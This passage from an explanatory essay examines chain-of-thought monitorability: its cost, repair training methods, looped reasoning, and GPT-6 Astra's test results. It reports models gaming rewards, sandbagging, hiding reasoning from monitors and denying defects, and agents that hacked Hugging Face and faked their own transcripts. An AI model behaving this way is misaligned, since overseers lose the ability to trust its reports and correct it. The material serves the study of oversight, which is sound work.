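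| Large model, brief thinking | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Small model, long thinking, same ability | 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Large model, longer thinking | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

Here the small model needs twice as many units to match the large model's brief answers, so the monitorability tax t is 1. With 20,000 units, a developer could instead let the large model think for longer, which would make it somewhat more capable than the small one. The gap between the second and third rows is the same tax measured in ability, which OpenAI calls small without giving a general figure. A customer using the small model would also wait for 20,000 tokens instead of 2,000, although a small model writes each one faster.

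Each model in the family was trained only once, and the medium-sized one was far from the trend, so luck in training may explain some of the differences. The models were also tested on the kinds of problem they had trained on. A small model might fall further behind on work unlike its training.

Asking the model questions after it answers takes less compute. OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and answer in its context and then asked questions such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". A monitor that read the model's reasoning about this question did better than one that read only the original reasoning, especially when the model had first answered with little effort. Reading only the reply helped less, because models admitted more in their reasoning than in what they told the user. A developer needs to ask only when an answer looks suspicious. OpenAI calls the results preliminary.

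Estimates of the tax depend on a reliable measure of monitorability, and that measure has needed correction. *Monitoring Monitorability* had shown an apparent drop late in one of OpenAI's large training runs, on a test for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the drop to noise. The model had largely stopped sandbagging, so the remaining "cases" were mostly ordinary mistakes that the reasoning could not have revealed. The corrected method uses 60% of the samples to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the rest to calculate the score. With this method, too few problems were left after about step 600 to report a score. The correction removes one piece of evidence that outcome training harms readable reasoning, but it doesn't show that outcome training is harmless.

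### Training models to reason more informatively

Several researchers tried to make reasoning more useful to a monitor instead of merely leaving it alone. In an early approach from 2024, called a prover-verifier game, a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check, which should also make them easier for people to follow. Baker and colleagues mention the game as a possible source of training signals for legibility. If a developer applied it to the private reasoning, the reward would again depend on another model's judgement of the text, and that kind of reward went wrong in their own experiment.

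Readability can also improve as a by-product of ordinary outcome training. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion weights, on various mixtures of tasks. The reward depended only on the answer's correctness and format. Monitorability usually rose during the first 300 updates and then levelled off or fell slightly, and how much it rose depended on the tasks. The table gives gains on the same 0-to-1 measure, averaged over both models:

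| Training tasks | Gain in updates 0–300 | Further gain in updates 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All kinds together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Training on instruction-following tasks, such as using a required format or including certain words, helped most. It also worked as a later stage. When Xiong and colleagues trained the larger model for 600 updates on the other tasks and then 600 on instructions, its best score was 0.639, compared with 0.542 for a model that never saw the instruction tasks. Mixing in the instruction tasks from the start reached 0.633 in only 800 updates. Most developers already train their models to follow instructions, so they could do this with little extra work.

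Ability generally rose, except when models were trained on instructions alone, so a developer would have to keep the other tasks in the mixture. Xiong and colleagues also found no dependable link between a model's ability and its monitorability, and allowing longer reasoning during training sometimes raised performance while limiting improvement in monitorability. They attribute the monitorability gains mainly to more predictable answers and greater attention to the prompt, rather than to the reasoning having more influence over the answer. A monitor may therefore predict such a model better without revealing much more about how it reaches a decision.

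Yan and Hewitt tried to repair the damage from faulty rewards with a method called reward description training. They first train the model normally and save its attempts with their rewards. Another model compares the attempts and proposes eight descriptions of what seems to be rewarded. The researchers keep the description that most increases an untrained copy's reward when added to the prompt. They then restart training with that description in the prompt for half of the attempts, but update the model as if it had never seen it. The model learns to mention what is actually rewarded without being prompted.

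After this training, the monitor flagged 85% of attempts that followed the faulty reward, up from 18%. The two average scores rose from 0.13 to 0.37 and from 0.17 to 0.59. Descriptions of the programming reward stated outright that it favoured solutions that fail a test, and the model began to write that it had to produce a "buggy solution". The models still followed the faulty reward 79% of the time, down from 87%, so the method helps a developer find the fault but doesn't remove it. Models trained on correct rewards also triggered more false alarms, mainly in the judging task.

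The main drawback is the need for a second training run, which roughly doubles the cost of this stage. Yan and Hewitt tested models of up to about 120 billion weights in runs of 120 to 800 updates, whereas DeepSeek's R1-Zero was trained for 10,400. A developer with a very expensive run might instead write the description after a smaller trial run, though that may not reveal the tricks a model would find in a longer one.

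Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, took a more general approach in October 2026. They reward reasoning for being informative about the answer that follows it, without any monitor in the loop. For one question the model writes several attempts, each with its own reasoning z and answer o. The reward for attempt i is

r_i = (1 / length of o_i) × [log P(o_i | z_i) − log(average of P(o_i | z_k) over all attempts k)]

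Here P(o | z) is the probability that the model gives answer o after reasoning z. Suppose the model makes four attempts and the answer is a single token. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.275 and the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If it has a probability of 0.8 after all four, the reward is 0, because the reasoning made no difference. Averaged over many attempts, the reward estimates the mutual information between reasoning and answer, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

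The method rewards the reasoning, so it technically breaks OpenAI's rule. Unlike a monitor reward, it does not penalise the model for mentioning any topic, and a plain statement that the model is about to cheat is highly informative. The model could develop a private code, in which odd phrases predict the answer perfectly but mean nothing to a reader. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model if its answers after the same reasoning differ much from those it would have given before this training, so words tend to keep their old meanings. They also concentrate the reward on the least informative attempts, because the average can be high even when a few attempts reveal nothing.

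They tested the method on models whose reasoning had already become less readable. One was gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, which they had trained to keep its reasoning short. Its readability on hard science questions, rated by another model from 0 to 4, had fallen from 3.794 to 3.480. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. It recovered 42% of the readability loss on a broader knowledge test and only 24% on AIME, a math competition. Performance on the knowledge test and AIME held steady or improved.

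A second model, with seven billion weights, had learned to cheat at programming without admitting it, much like the one in OpenAI's experiment. The method produced these changes:

| | Before | After, with the penalty for changed meanings | After, without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Genuine solutions | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
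| Other attempts flagged wrongly | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

The penalty makes the model more useful and the monitor more reliable, but the monitor still misses more than 60% of the remaining cheating. Much of the improvement came from the model cheating less, rather than disclosing its cheating more often. Less cheating is welcome, but a developer who only wants to observe a model can't assume this training leaves its behaviour unchanged.

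The third test used a model that had learned to hide its reasoning just from reading invented documents about how developers monitor AI systems. Acting as a customer-support agent, it denied product defects in 56% of the relevant conversations before the new training, and the monitor caught 40% of those denials. After the training, it denied defects in 25% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials.

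Better reasoning was also longer reasoning. Anwar and colleagues report the average number of sentences on the hard science questions, for gpt-oss-120b in its original form and after training for brevity. If the cost of use rises in step with the number of sentences and ability stays the same, their figures give rough values for the tax t and for the lag, with d the time in which effective compute doubles:

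| Starting model | Limit on changes | Sentences before | Sentences after | t | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Tight | 70.8 | 80.6 | 0.14 | 0.19 d |
| Original | Looser | 70.8 | 114.5 | 0.62 | 0.69 d |
| Trained for brevity | Tight | 24.1 | 31.6 | 0.31 | 0.39 d |
| Trained for brevity | Looser | 24.1 | 34.8 | 0.44 | 0.53 d |

The lower rows matter more for competition, because a rival that cares only about cost will train for brevity. All four lags are less than one doubling. On a test of ethical judgement, a smaller model's reasoning nearly doubled in length, and it more than doubled when the prompt hinted at an answer. Those increases would put the tax between about 0.9 and 1.25.

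For the original model, the share of attempts on these questions in which some stretch of reasoning measurably changed the answer rose only from 42% to between 43% and 46%, well within the margin of error. The method therefore repaired damaged reasoning more convincingly than it improved healthy reasoning. On three safety tests, however, it made a seven-billion-weight model's behaviour easier to predict. Anwar and colleagues have not shown that the gains survive further training or carry over to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents.

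A laboratory could have tried this method much earlier, since the experiments needed only open models and no discovery made after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. The method reuses the groups of attempts that DeepSeek's training algorithm already generates, so it needs almost no extra sampling, but it must score every answer against every piece of reasoning in the group, or 256 combinations for sixteen attempts. A few million dollars of research funding in 2025, with access to one large training run, might have given developers a tested repair method before the first frontier models became harder to monitor. It would have helped only with reasoning that the model still does in words.

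## When models need less written reasoning

Every repair to written reasoning applies only to reasoning that a model still writes down. In 2026 OpenAI's newest models began to write less of it because they could work out more before writing anything. This decline can happen even without a faulty reward or a monitor in the training loop.

### What fits between two tokens

GPT-3 could do only about 400 operations in sequence before it had to write a token. A longer prompt doesn't raise that number, because each layer can use only what the layers below it computed about earlier tokens. If a problem consists of 40,000 operations, each needing the result of the one before, GPT-3 has to run at least 100 times and write about 100 tokens along the way.

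In practice the model needs more, because a token can't hold much information. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each one holds at most log2(200,000), or about 17.6 bits, while the internal state behind it consists of thousands of numbers. The model has to compress its progress into a word or two and then continue from there.

The limit applies only to steps that must follow one another. Adding a thousand numbers one at a time takes 999 steps. Adding them in pairs, then adding the pairs' totals, and so on, takes ten rounds, and a network can do all the sums in a round at once. Better training can therefore reduce the text a model needs without changing its design. The model may learn to do more of the work in parallel, or it may memorize part of the answer.

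Latent reasoning raises the limit on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. A looped transformer does this by repeating layers. Another method feeds the model's internal state into the next run in place of a word, so the chain of thought continues as numbers that nobody can read.

Looping lets a developer get more performance from a smaller and cheaper model, as Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains. The looped layers reuse their weights, which saves memory, but the computer still has to do the arithmetic on every pass. The cost of an answer is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by the number of layer passes per token. In this invented example, each version reaches the same answer:

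| Design | Layer passes per token | Tokens written | Total layer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 layers, no loop | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| 64 layers, run twice | 128 | 600 | 76,800 |
| 64 layers, run twice | 128 | 300 | 38,400 |

Doubling the passes saves computation only if the text shrinks by more than half. In the last row it shrinks by 70%, and the developer saves 40% of the computation. An overseer gets 300 tokens to read instead of 1,000, and the model's opaque serial depth has doubled, so there is twice as much hidden work behind each token. The same change saves the computation and removes the text, so a developer can't get the saving without losing the text. The studies of small looped models found savings of 50% to 90%.

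### The report about Astra

On 1 September 2026 The Information reported, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the work, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had helped investigate the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and the investigators had relied heavily on what the agents wrote to themselves. His main worry was that OpenAI or a rival would increase recurrent depth until models reasoned almost entirely in numbers. Others thought no company should give up any monitorability for performance.

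Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered within hours that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race into unmonitorability. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (The Next Web, 2026) pointed out that he had co-written the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Some of the alarmed researchers were relieved, and several called for an industry standard.

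If Pachocki's figure is right, it rules out the worst fear, a model that reasons only in numbers, because such a model would need to loop hundreds of times. If GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, are equally deep, Astra does at most twice as much in sequence per token as they do. Doubling GPT-3's depth would only cut the problem that took it 100 tokens to about 50. But outsiders can't check the figure. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post, in which he did not deny the looping. Depth also doesn't measure how well a model uses the steps it has.

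### What the tests on Astra found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation that came out with the model on 3 September, reports a substantial decrease in the monitorability of its chain of thought. OpenAI used the tests that Guan and colleagues had designed, in which a second model tries to work out what the first one did. The monitor saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and answers, or both:

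| What the monitor saw | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Less monitorable at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap at longer lengths |
| Actions and answers only | More monitorable |
| Both | Less monitorable at most lengths |

OpenAI found that the improvement in the middle row reflected franker answers from Astra in only some tests. In others, it came from quirks in the scoring, or from Astra being worse than Sol at hiding a violation it had been told to commit.

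Most of the overall loss in monitorability came from short reasoning. Astra tended to leave out the evidence a monitor needed, and it wrote little or no reasoning more often than Sol did. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, the gap in monitorability mostly closed in several tests. A developer could therefore recover some monitorability by having Astra think for longer, but this would use more computation and slow its answers. At the medium setting, Astra's reasoning was substantially shorter than Sol's, so customers who keep that setting get less monitorable behaviour.

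Two tests still showed a loss at matched lengths, one on destructive actions and the other on health questions where a patient's stated opinion might sway the answer. In the health test, Astra's answers shifted with the patient's opinion, but its written reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers also mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. A model trying to hide the influence would be unlikely to admit it to the user, so a better explanation is that the written reasoning had less to do with producing the answer. It isn't clear that this also explains the loss on destructive actions.

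The wording also changed slightly. On coding tasks that the models could complete only by breaking a rule, Astra often described the workaround as ordinary code tidying, while Sol more openly called it a way round the rule. OpenAI says this is consistent with more motivated reasoning, but does not treat it as proof of deliberate concealment.

OpenAI also tested Astra with its reasoning switched off. Astra could do far more this way than earlier models could, including on tasks where it had to answer immediately with a number and so couldn't write out its working in the answer. OpenAI said it had no plans to offer this setting to customers.

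The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measured this ability with competition mathematics problems, rating their difficulty by how long they take humans. Without writing anything before answering, Sol solved half the problems at a difficulty of 3.6 minutes, and Astra solved half at 30.9 minutes. This is an 8.6-fold increase, or about three doublings, from one model to the next.

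The Institute warned that the estimate might be inflated because some problems or their solutions may have been in Astra's training data. It had little time for the work and did not test whether Astra evades monitors. One critic, extrapolating from earlier models, had expected a figure of 5 to 9 minutes, which would still be 1.4 to 2.5 times Sol's. The Institute could generally follow what Astra did write, but found the style more compressed and more of the phrases unclear.

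OpenAI then told the models to avoid detection. Monitors that read only the reasoning missed Astra much more often than Sol, especially when Astra was using little reasoning. When both models deliberately underperformed on a test of dangerous knowledge and tried to hide it, such a monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's cases and nearly all of Sol's. Just telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write less. Monitors that also had access to its actions caught nearly all the sabotage. But deliberate underperformance leaves few suspicious actions, and OpenAI concluded that it would probably not catch such underperformance reliably.

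Monitors still worked when Astra needed to write out its reasoning. OpenAI gave it hidden mathematics problems to solve while it did other work, choosing problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. A monitor with access to everything always detected this. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. This is a little too optimistic, because the written part of a bad plan, such as a timetable or a list of files, may be harmless in itself.

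### Control over the chain of thought

A model that can control its written reasoning can also make that reasoning misleading. In March 2026 OpenAI published CoT-Control, a way to measure this control. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

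The results were good news, as the title of OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* suggests. Thirteen models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% for control. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but models that thought for longer had less. Reinforcement learning also seemed to reduce control. OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, lost more than nine-tenths of its control while training on mathematics. OpenAI said it did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

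It didn't. In September OpenAI compared three of its models on chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. It compared similar lengths because long reasoning is harder to control:

| Model | Chains of thought that obeyed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The rise held across three sets of questions and eight types of instruction. When told to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem, GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing the instruction and then ignored it. Sol used symbols instead of prose, and Astra wrote out the whole calculation in alternating letters. In another example, the models were told to name the official once known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything but the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug by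 the window, and still gave the right name. An overseer reading that text would learn nothing about the answer, though the example proves little about harder tasks because recalling a name takes no reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute also found a large rise, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra. It used its own test, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. It too found that control declined over longer stretches of reasoning.

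It is harder to explain why Astra's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI reports did not happen with previous models. OLMo-3-7B's reinforcement learning covered only mathematics, which doesn't reward a model for following instructions about how it writes. Astra's training was probably much broader. Pachocki writes that modern models' reasoning is increasingly mixed with talking to people, using tools and working with other AI systems, and that developers have to supervise many of those exchanges. A model that learns to follow instructions in all of them may also do so in its private reasoning. This is a guess, but it would explain both results. It also suggests that findings about small models trained on a single subject are a poor basis for promises about frontier models.

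A model's control over its written reasoning is only a warning sign that it might evade a monitor. In some tests from OpenAI's later research, models with more control were no better at evasion, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

### The dispute over the cause

With the Astra results, OpenAI said it was "quite confident" that changes in architecture had not caused the increase in control, and "fairly confident" that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it. Three days later, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought was "progressively diminishing". Besides the mixing of reasoning with supervised communication, he attributed this to models' growing skill at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning, and to better pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns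 to predict text. He said better pretraining had made models much smarter even without written reasoning.

His essay also explains why this matters so much to OpenAI's plan. OpenAI's rule against grading the reasoning can only protect a monitor's view of the ability a model gains by reasoning, not of what it can do before it starts. As models become able to do more without reasoning first, the same monitor covers a smaller share of their ability, even if OpenAI follows all its own rules.

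Critics thought the drop was too large for this explanation. Astra's results were far worse than they had expected from earlier models, and the reversal in reinforcement learning suggested that something specific in the training had changed. Looping was an obvious possible cause. Training data was another, because the internet now contains much discussion of how laboratories monitor their models. There is some experimental support for this idea. Anwar and colleagues started one of their tests from a model that had learned to hide its reasoning just by reading invented documents about such monitoring. Accidental grading was also possible, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both found cases of it in their own training.

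On 10 November 2026 OpenAI published a study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which Pachocki helped to supervise. It covers two stand-ins for monitorability, the ability to reason without writing and control over the chain of thought, and finds different causes for each:

| What OpenAI examined | Reasoning without writing | Control over the chain of thought |
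|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining | Improves it | |
| Architecture | Some changes improve it | |
| Reinforcement learning | | Can increase it |
| Training data written by models | | Can increase it |

The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

They judge pretraining by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

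perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely options. Lower is better. A link with unwritten reasoning is easy to imagine. A model that has to predict the word after "the total comes to" must do the sum in a single run, so learning to predict well also means learning to calculate without writing.

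OpenAI has also published its models' perplexity over time. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then began to improve markedly with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from reasoning models, whose gains come from written reasoning. This weakens the argument that Astra's drop was too large, because a trend based on years of flat pretraining would not capture the effect of pretraining improving again.

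OpenAI's evidence doesn't settle the matter. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how it was measured, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. The company is also judging its own design choices, and it looks better if its models got smarter than if it changed the architecture or made a mistake.

Some of the disagreement disappears when control over the reasoning is separated from the ability to reason without writing. OpenAI's denial about architecture concerned control. The critics of looping mainly feared unwritten reasoning, and OpenAI reported in its November study that some architectural changes improve it. Control had also jumped from 1.7% to 16.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, before the model that prompted the report about looping. So the evidence favours OpenAI on control, but the critics may still be right about unwritten reasoning.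 According to the system card, the two rose together in Astra, which makes it harder to argue that a cause of one had no effect on the other.

OpenAI could narrow this down by training two modest models on the same data, one with loops and one without, until they reached the same perplexity. It could then give both the tests it gave Astra, and any remaining gap in reasoning without writing would come from the looping. Repeating the comparison with documents about monitoring removed from the data would test the other cause critics suspect. An outside laboratory could run this on small open models, though the trouble with OLMo-3-7B shows how much the results might differ from those for frontier models.

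### What a rule on method could buy

The cause matters because a rule about training methods can only remove the part of the loss that the method produced. Suppose that the longest problem a model can solve without writing doubles every T months, and that a rule, such as a limit on looping, makes it f times shorter than it would otherwise be. Unwritten ability then reaches any given level later by

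delay = T × log2(f)

| Reduction from the rule (f) | T = 3 months | T = 6 months | T = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 20 months | 40 months |

If OpenAI is right that general capability explains most of the decline, f is close to 1 and the rule would achieve almost nothing. If instead looping had doubled Astra's result on the UK test, Astra would have managed about 15.5 minutes without it, still 4.3 times Sol's result. The rule would be more valuable if the critics are right. Their account is also more hopeful, because a developer can reverse a design choice more easily than it can make a model less intelligent.

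The formula assumes that a rule lowers the level of unwritten ability without slowing its growth, which is too pessimistic for some tasks. A network of fixed depth can do only so many steps in sequence, however good its pretraining, so a limit on depth puts a ceiling on its unwritten ability on problems that can't be solved in parallel or from memory. Astra's results on the hidden mathematics problems suggest that it is still under that ceiling. Rules on depth may therefore keep long, intricate plans visible to overseers for years, but do little about misbehaviour that takes hardly any thought, such as claiming to have finished a job after a tool has failed. To slow the loss of visibility there, a rule would have to restrain pretraining, and therefore capability.

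Developers can also try to learn more from the reasoning that models still write. Anwar and colleagues' training made damaged reasoning more informative, and Pachocki hopes that a better understanding of how training objectives interact will help. He also wants monitors with direct access to the network's internal activity, which would not depend on words. He does not consider the problem insurmountable, but he expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back progress in AI.

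In the Astra documentation, OpenAI said it would not accept further degradation beyond a limit unless it found new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. It promised to share more about its approach in the coming months. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that this model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

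## How much delay competition allowed

OpenAI has said that it will not let monitorability fall below some limit. Keeping to the limit could mean holding back a better model while rivals release theirs. Whether a leading developer can do this depends on how far ahead it is and how much delay the limit causes.

### How close the rivals were

The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model has the highest. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

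A model often loses the lead to its own developer's next one. OpenAI's o3-pro, for example, lost it to GPT-5, and GPT-5 lost it to GPT-5 Pro. A developer weighing a delay cares more about when another company will catch up, which Epoch AI's scores and release dates also show:

| Model | Released | First higher score from another company | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 |
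| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 |

The scores are uncertain by several points, and the table counts even a tiny improvement as overtaking. It also leaves out models that companies have built but not released. A second index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026), gives similar results. In June 2026 it scored Anthropic's best available model at 56 and OpenAI's at 55.

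Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of statistical resamples. When Epoch required an outright higher score, the lag was six months.

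Even that may be too short, because open models do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If this applies to Epoch AI's index, the four-month lag is closer to eight. In cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, an open model from June, compared with six to ten months in its earlier tests.

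DeepSeek's R1 followed o1-preview by four months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, whereas open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. But a developer that matches a rival's benchmark scores doesn't necessarily win its customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think the open models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic earns its money from, so a leading developer probably loses more business now when open models are a few months behind than it did in early 2025.

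### From tax to months

The formula lag = d × log2(1 + t) converts a monitorability tax t into a delay, where d is the time in which effective compute doubles. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3 in 2020 and about 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5 in 2025, though it labels the second figure speculative. On these estimates, training computation doubled 7.7 times in 62 months, or about once every eight months. Effective compute grows faster because methods also improve, so eight months is a high estimate of d. If better methods contributed as much as extra computing power, d would be four months.

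The smallest of the three taxes below is the cost of the repair training that Anwar and colleagues tried on a model trained to reason briefly. This figure assumes that cost rises with the length of the reasoning. The other two are the low and high estimates for refusing looped transformers, based on studies of small models.

| What the developer does | t | Lag if d is 4 months | Lag if d is 8 months |
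|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs shortened reasoning | 0.44 | 2.1 months | 4.2 months |
| Refuses looping, low estimate | 1 | 4.0 months | 8.0 months |
| Refuses looping, high estimate | 9 | 13.3 months | 26.6 months |

With the faster doubling time, the repair delays a developer by 64 days. That is shorter than GPT-5's lead over other companies but longer than Gemini 3 Pro's, so a leader that made the repair would sometimes have stayed ahead. A leader that refused looping would have fallen behind its closed rivals even at the low estimate of the delay, to about level with the best open models. At the high estimate, even a lead as long as GPT-4's would not have kept it ahead.

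Rearranging the formula gives the largest tax a developer can pay without losing its lead:

largest t = 2^(margin / d) − 1

| Margin | Length | Largest t if d is 4 months | Largest t if d is 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over other companies | 11.6 months | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 over other companies | 3.4 months | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro over other companies | 0.8 months | 0.14 | 0.07 |
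| Closed models over open ones, early 2026 | 4 months | 1.0 | 0.41 |

OpenAI could therefore have accepted a large capability penalty for readable reasoning in 2023, but there was no penalty then. By the time there was one, leads were much shorter. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top score grew 90% faster after April 2024. Faster progress lets a developer make up a given shortfall sooner, but it also lets rivals close a given lead sooner.

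Replacing a large model with a smaller one that thinks for longer could set a frontier developer back by months. GPT-5.4 mini came out in the same month as GPT-5.4 and scored 7.3 points lower, even though Epoch AI lists the mini at a very high reasoning setting. The top score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so the gap equals about five and a half months of progress. OpenAI did not design the mini as a monitorable substitute, and a model built for that purpose might do better.

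Losing first place is also less serious than it may look from the tables. None of Anthropic's released models had the top score on Epoch AI's index between August 2025 and June 2026. Yet Cloutier and colleagues put the company's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion, and credit coding and agent work for the growth. A company with a product that customers like can evidently do well while trailing by one to three months. It is much less certain that it could do well while trailing by eight, especially if its own models do much of its research, because a weaker model would then slow work on the next one.

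### When the gap is a ceiling

The formula works only if extra computing power can eventually make up for the missing performance, and sometimes it can't. Voting among 64 attempts uses six doublings of computing power, which counts as two years of progress under the formula if d is four months, but it raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only four points.

If capability hits a ceiling, t is infinite and the lag keeps growing. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, an ordinary model that answers without a long chain of thought, in the same week of April 2025 as o3. GPT-4.1 scored 137.5 on Epoch AI's index and o3 scored 147.1, a gap of about seven months at 16 points a year. If ordinary models had never improved after that, the gap would have grown to 23.8 points, or about 18 months, by the release of GPT-5.5 Pro a year later.

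In reality, ordinary models kept improving after GPT-4.1, and a good scaffold would have raised GPT-4.1's score somewhat. But the example shows why a developer needs to know whether legibility imposes a constant delay or a ceiling before it makes any promise to customers or regulators. A developer with a three-month lead can accept a constant two-month delay and stay ahead. If the legible design has reached a ceiling, the same developer loses its lead after three months, whatever its budget.

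### What readable reasoning earns its owner

Developers recover some of the tax because they also use the reasoning it preserves. In OpenAI's 2025 experiments, the monitor's early alarms about skipped tests helped the researchers repair the training tasks. A coding model that skips tests is a bad product, so OpenAI would have wanted to know about the skipped tests even if it had no interest in safety.

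Readable reasoning is also useful after an accident. Greenblatt said the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had been very interested in tampering with their own transcripts and had faked tool calls. He argued that if they had been able to reason at length without writing, they could have built an elaborate false record. An investigator with only the record of actions would have had trouble spotting it. Hashim reports that many critics think OpenAI could have stopped the attack much sooner by monitoring the reasoning better. Many other cases have needed investigating. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

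A third use is in deciding whether to continue training. Pachocki and his colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, the documents in which it argues that a model is safe enough to train or use. Without it, a developer may have to pause more often or find other evidence. As a rough estimate from the formula, avoiding an 11-day pause would make up for a tax of about 0.06 if d is four months and 0.03 if d is eight.

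The benefit depends on the monitor, however. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra breaking rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not report how many records the comparison covered or why the monitor got worse. A convincing explanation may have led it to drop a justified suspicion. The Institute warned that models from the same family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked the Institute to process the raw reasoning only with OpenAI's models. In other research, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that they missed from actions alone.

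### Why OpenAI hid the reasoning from customers

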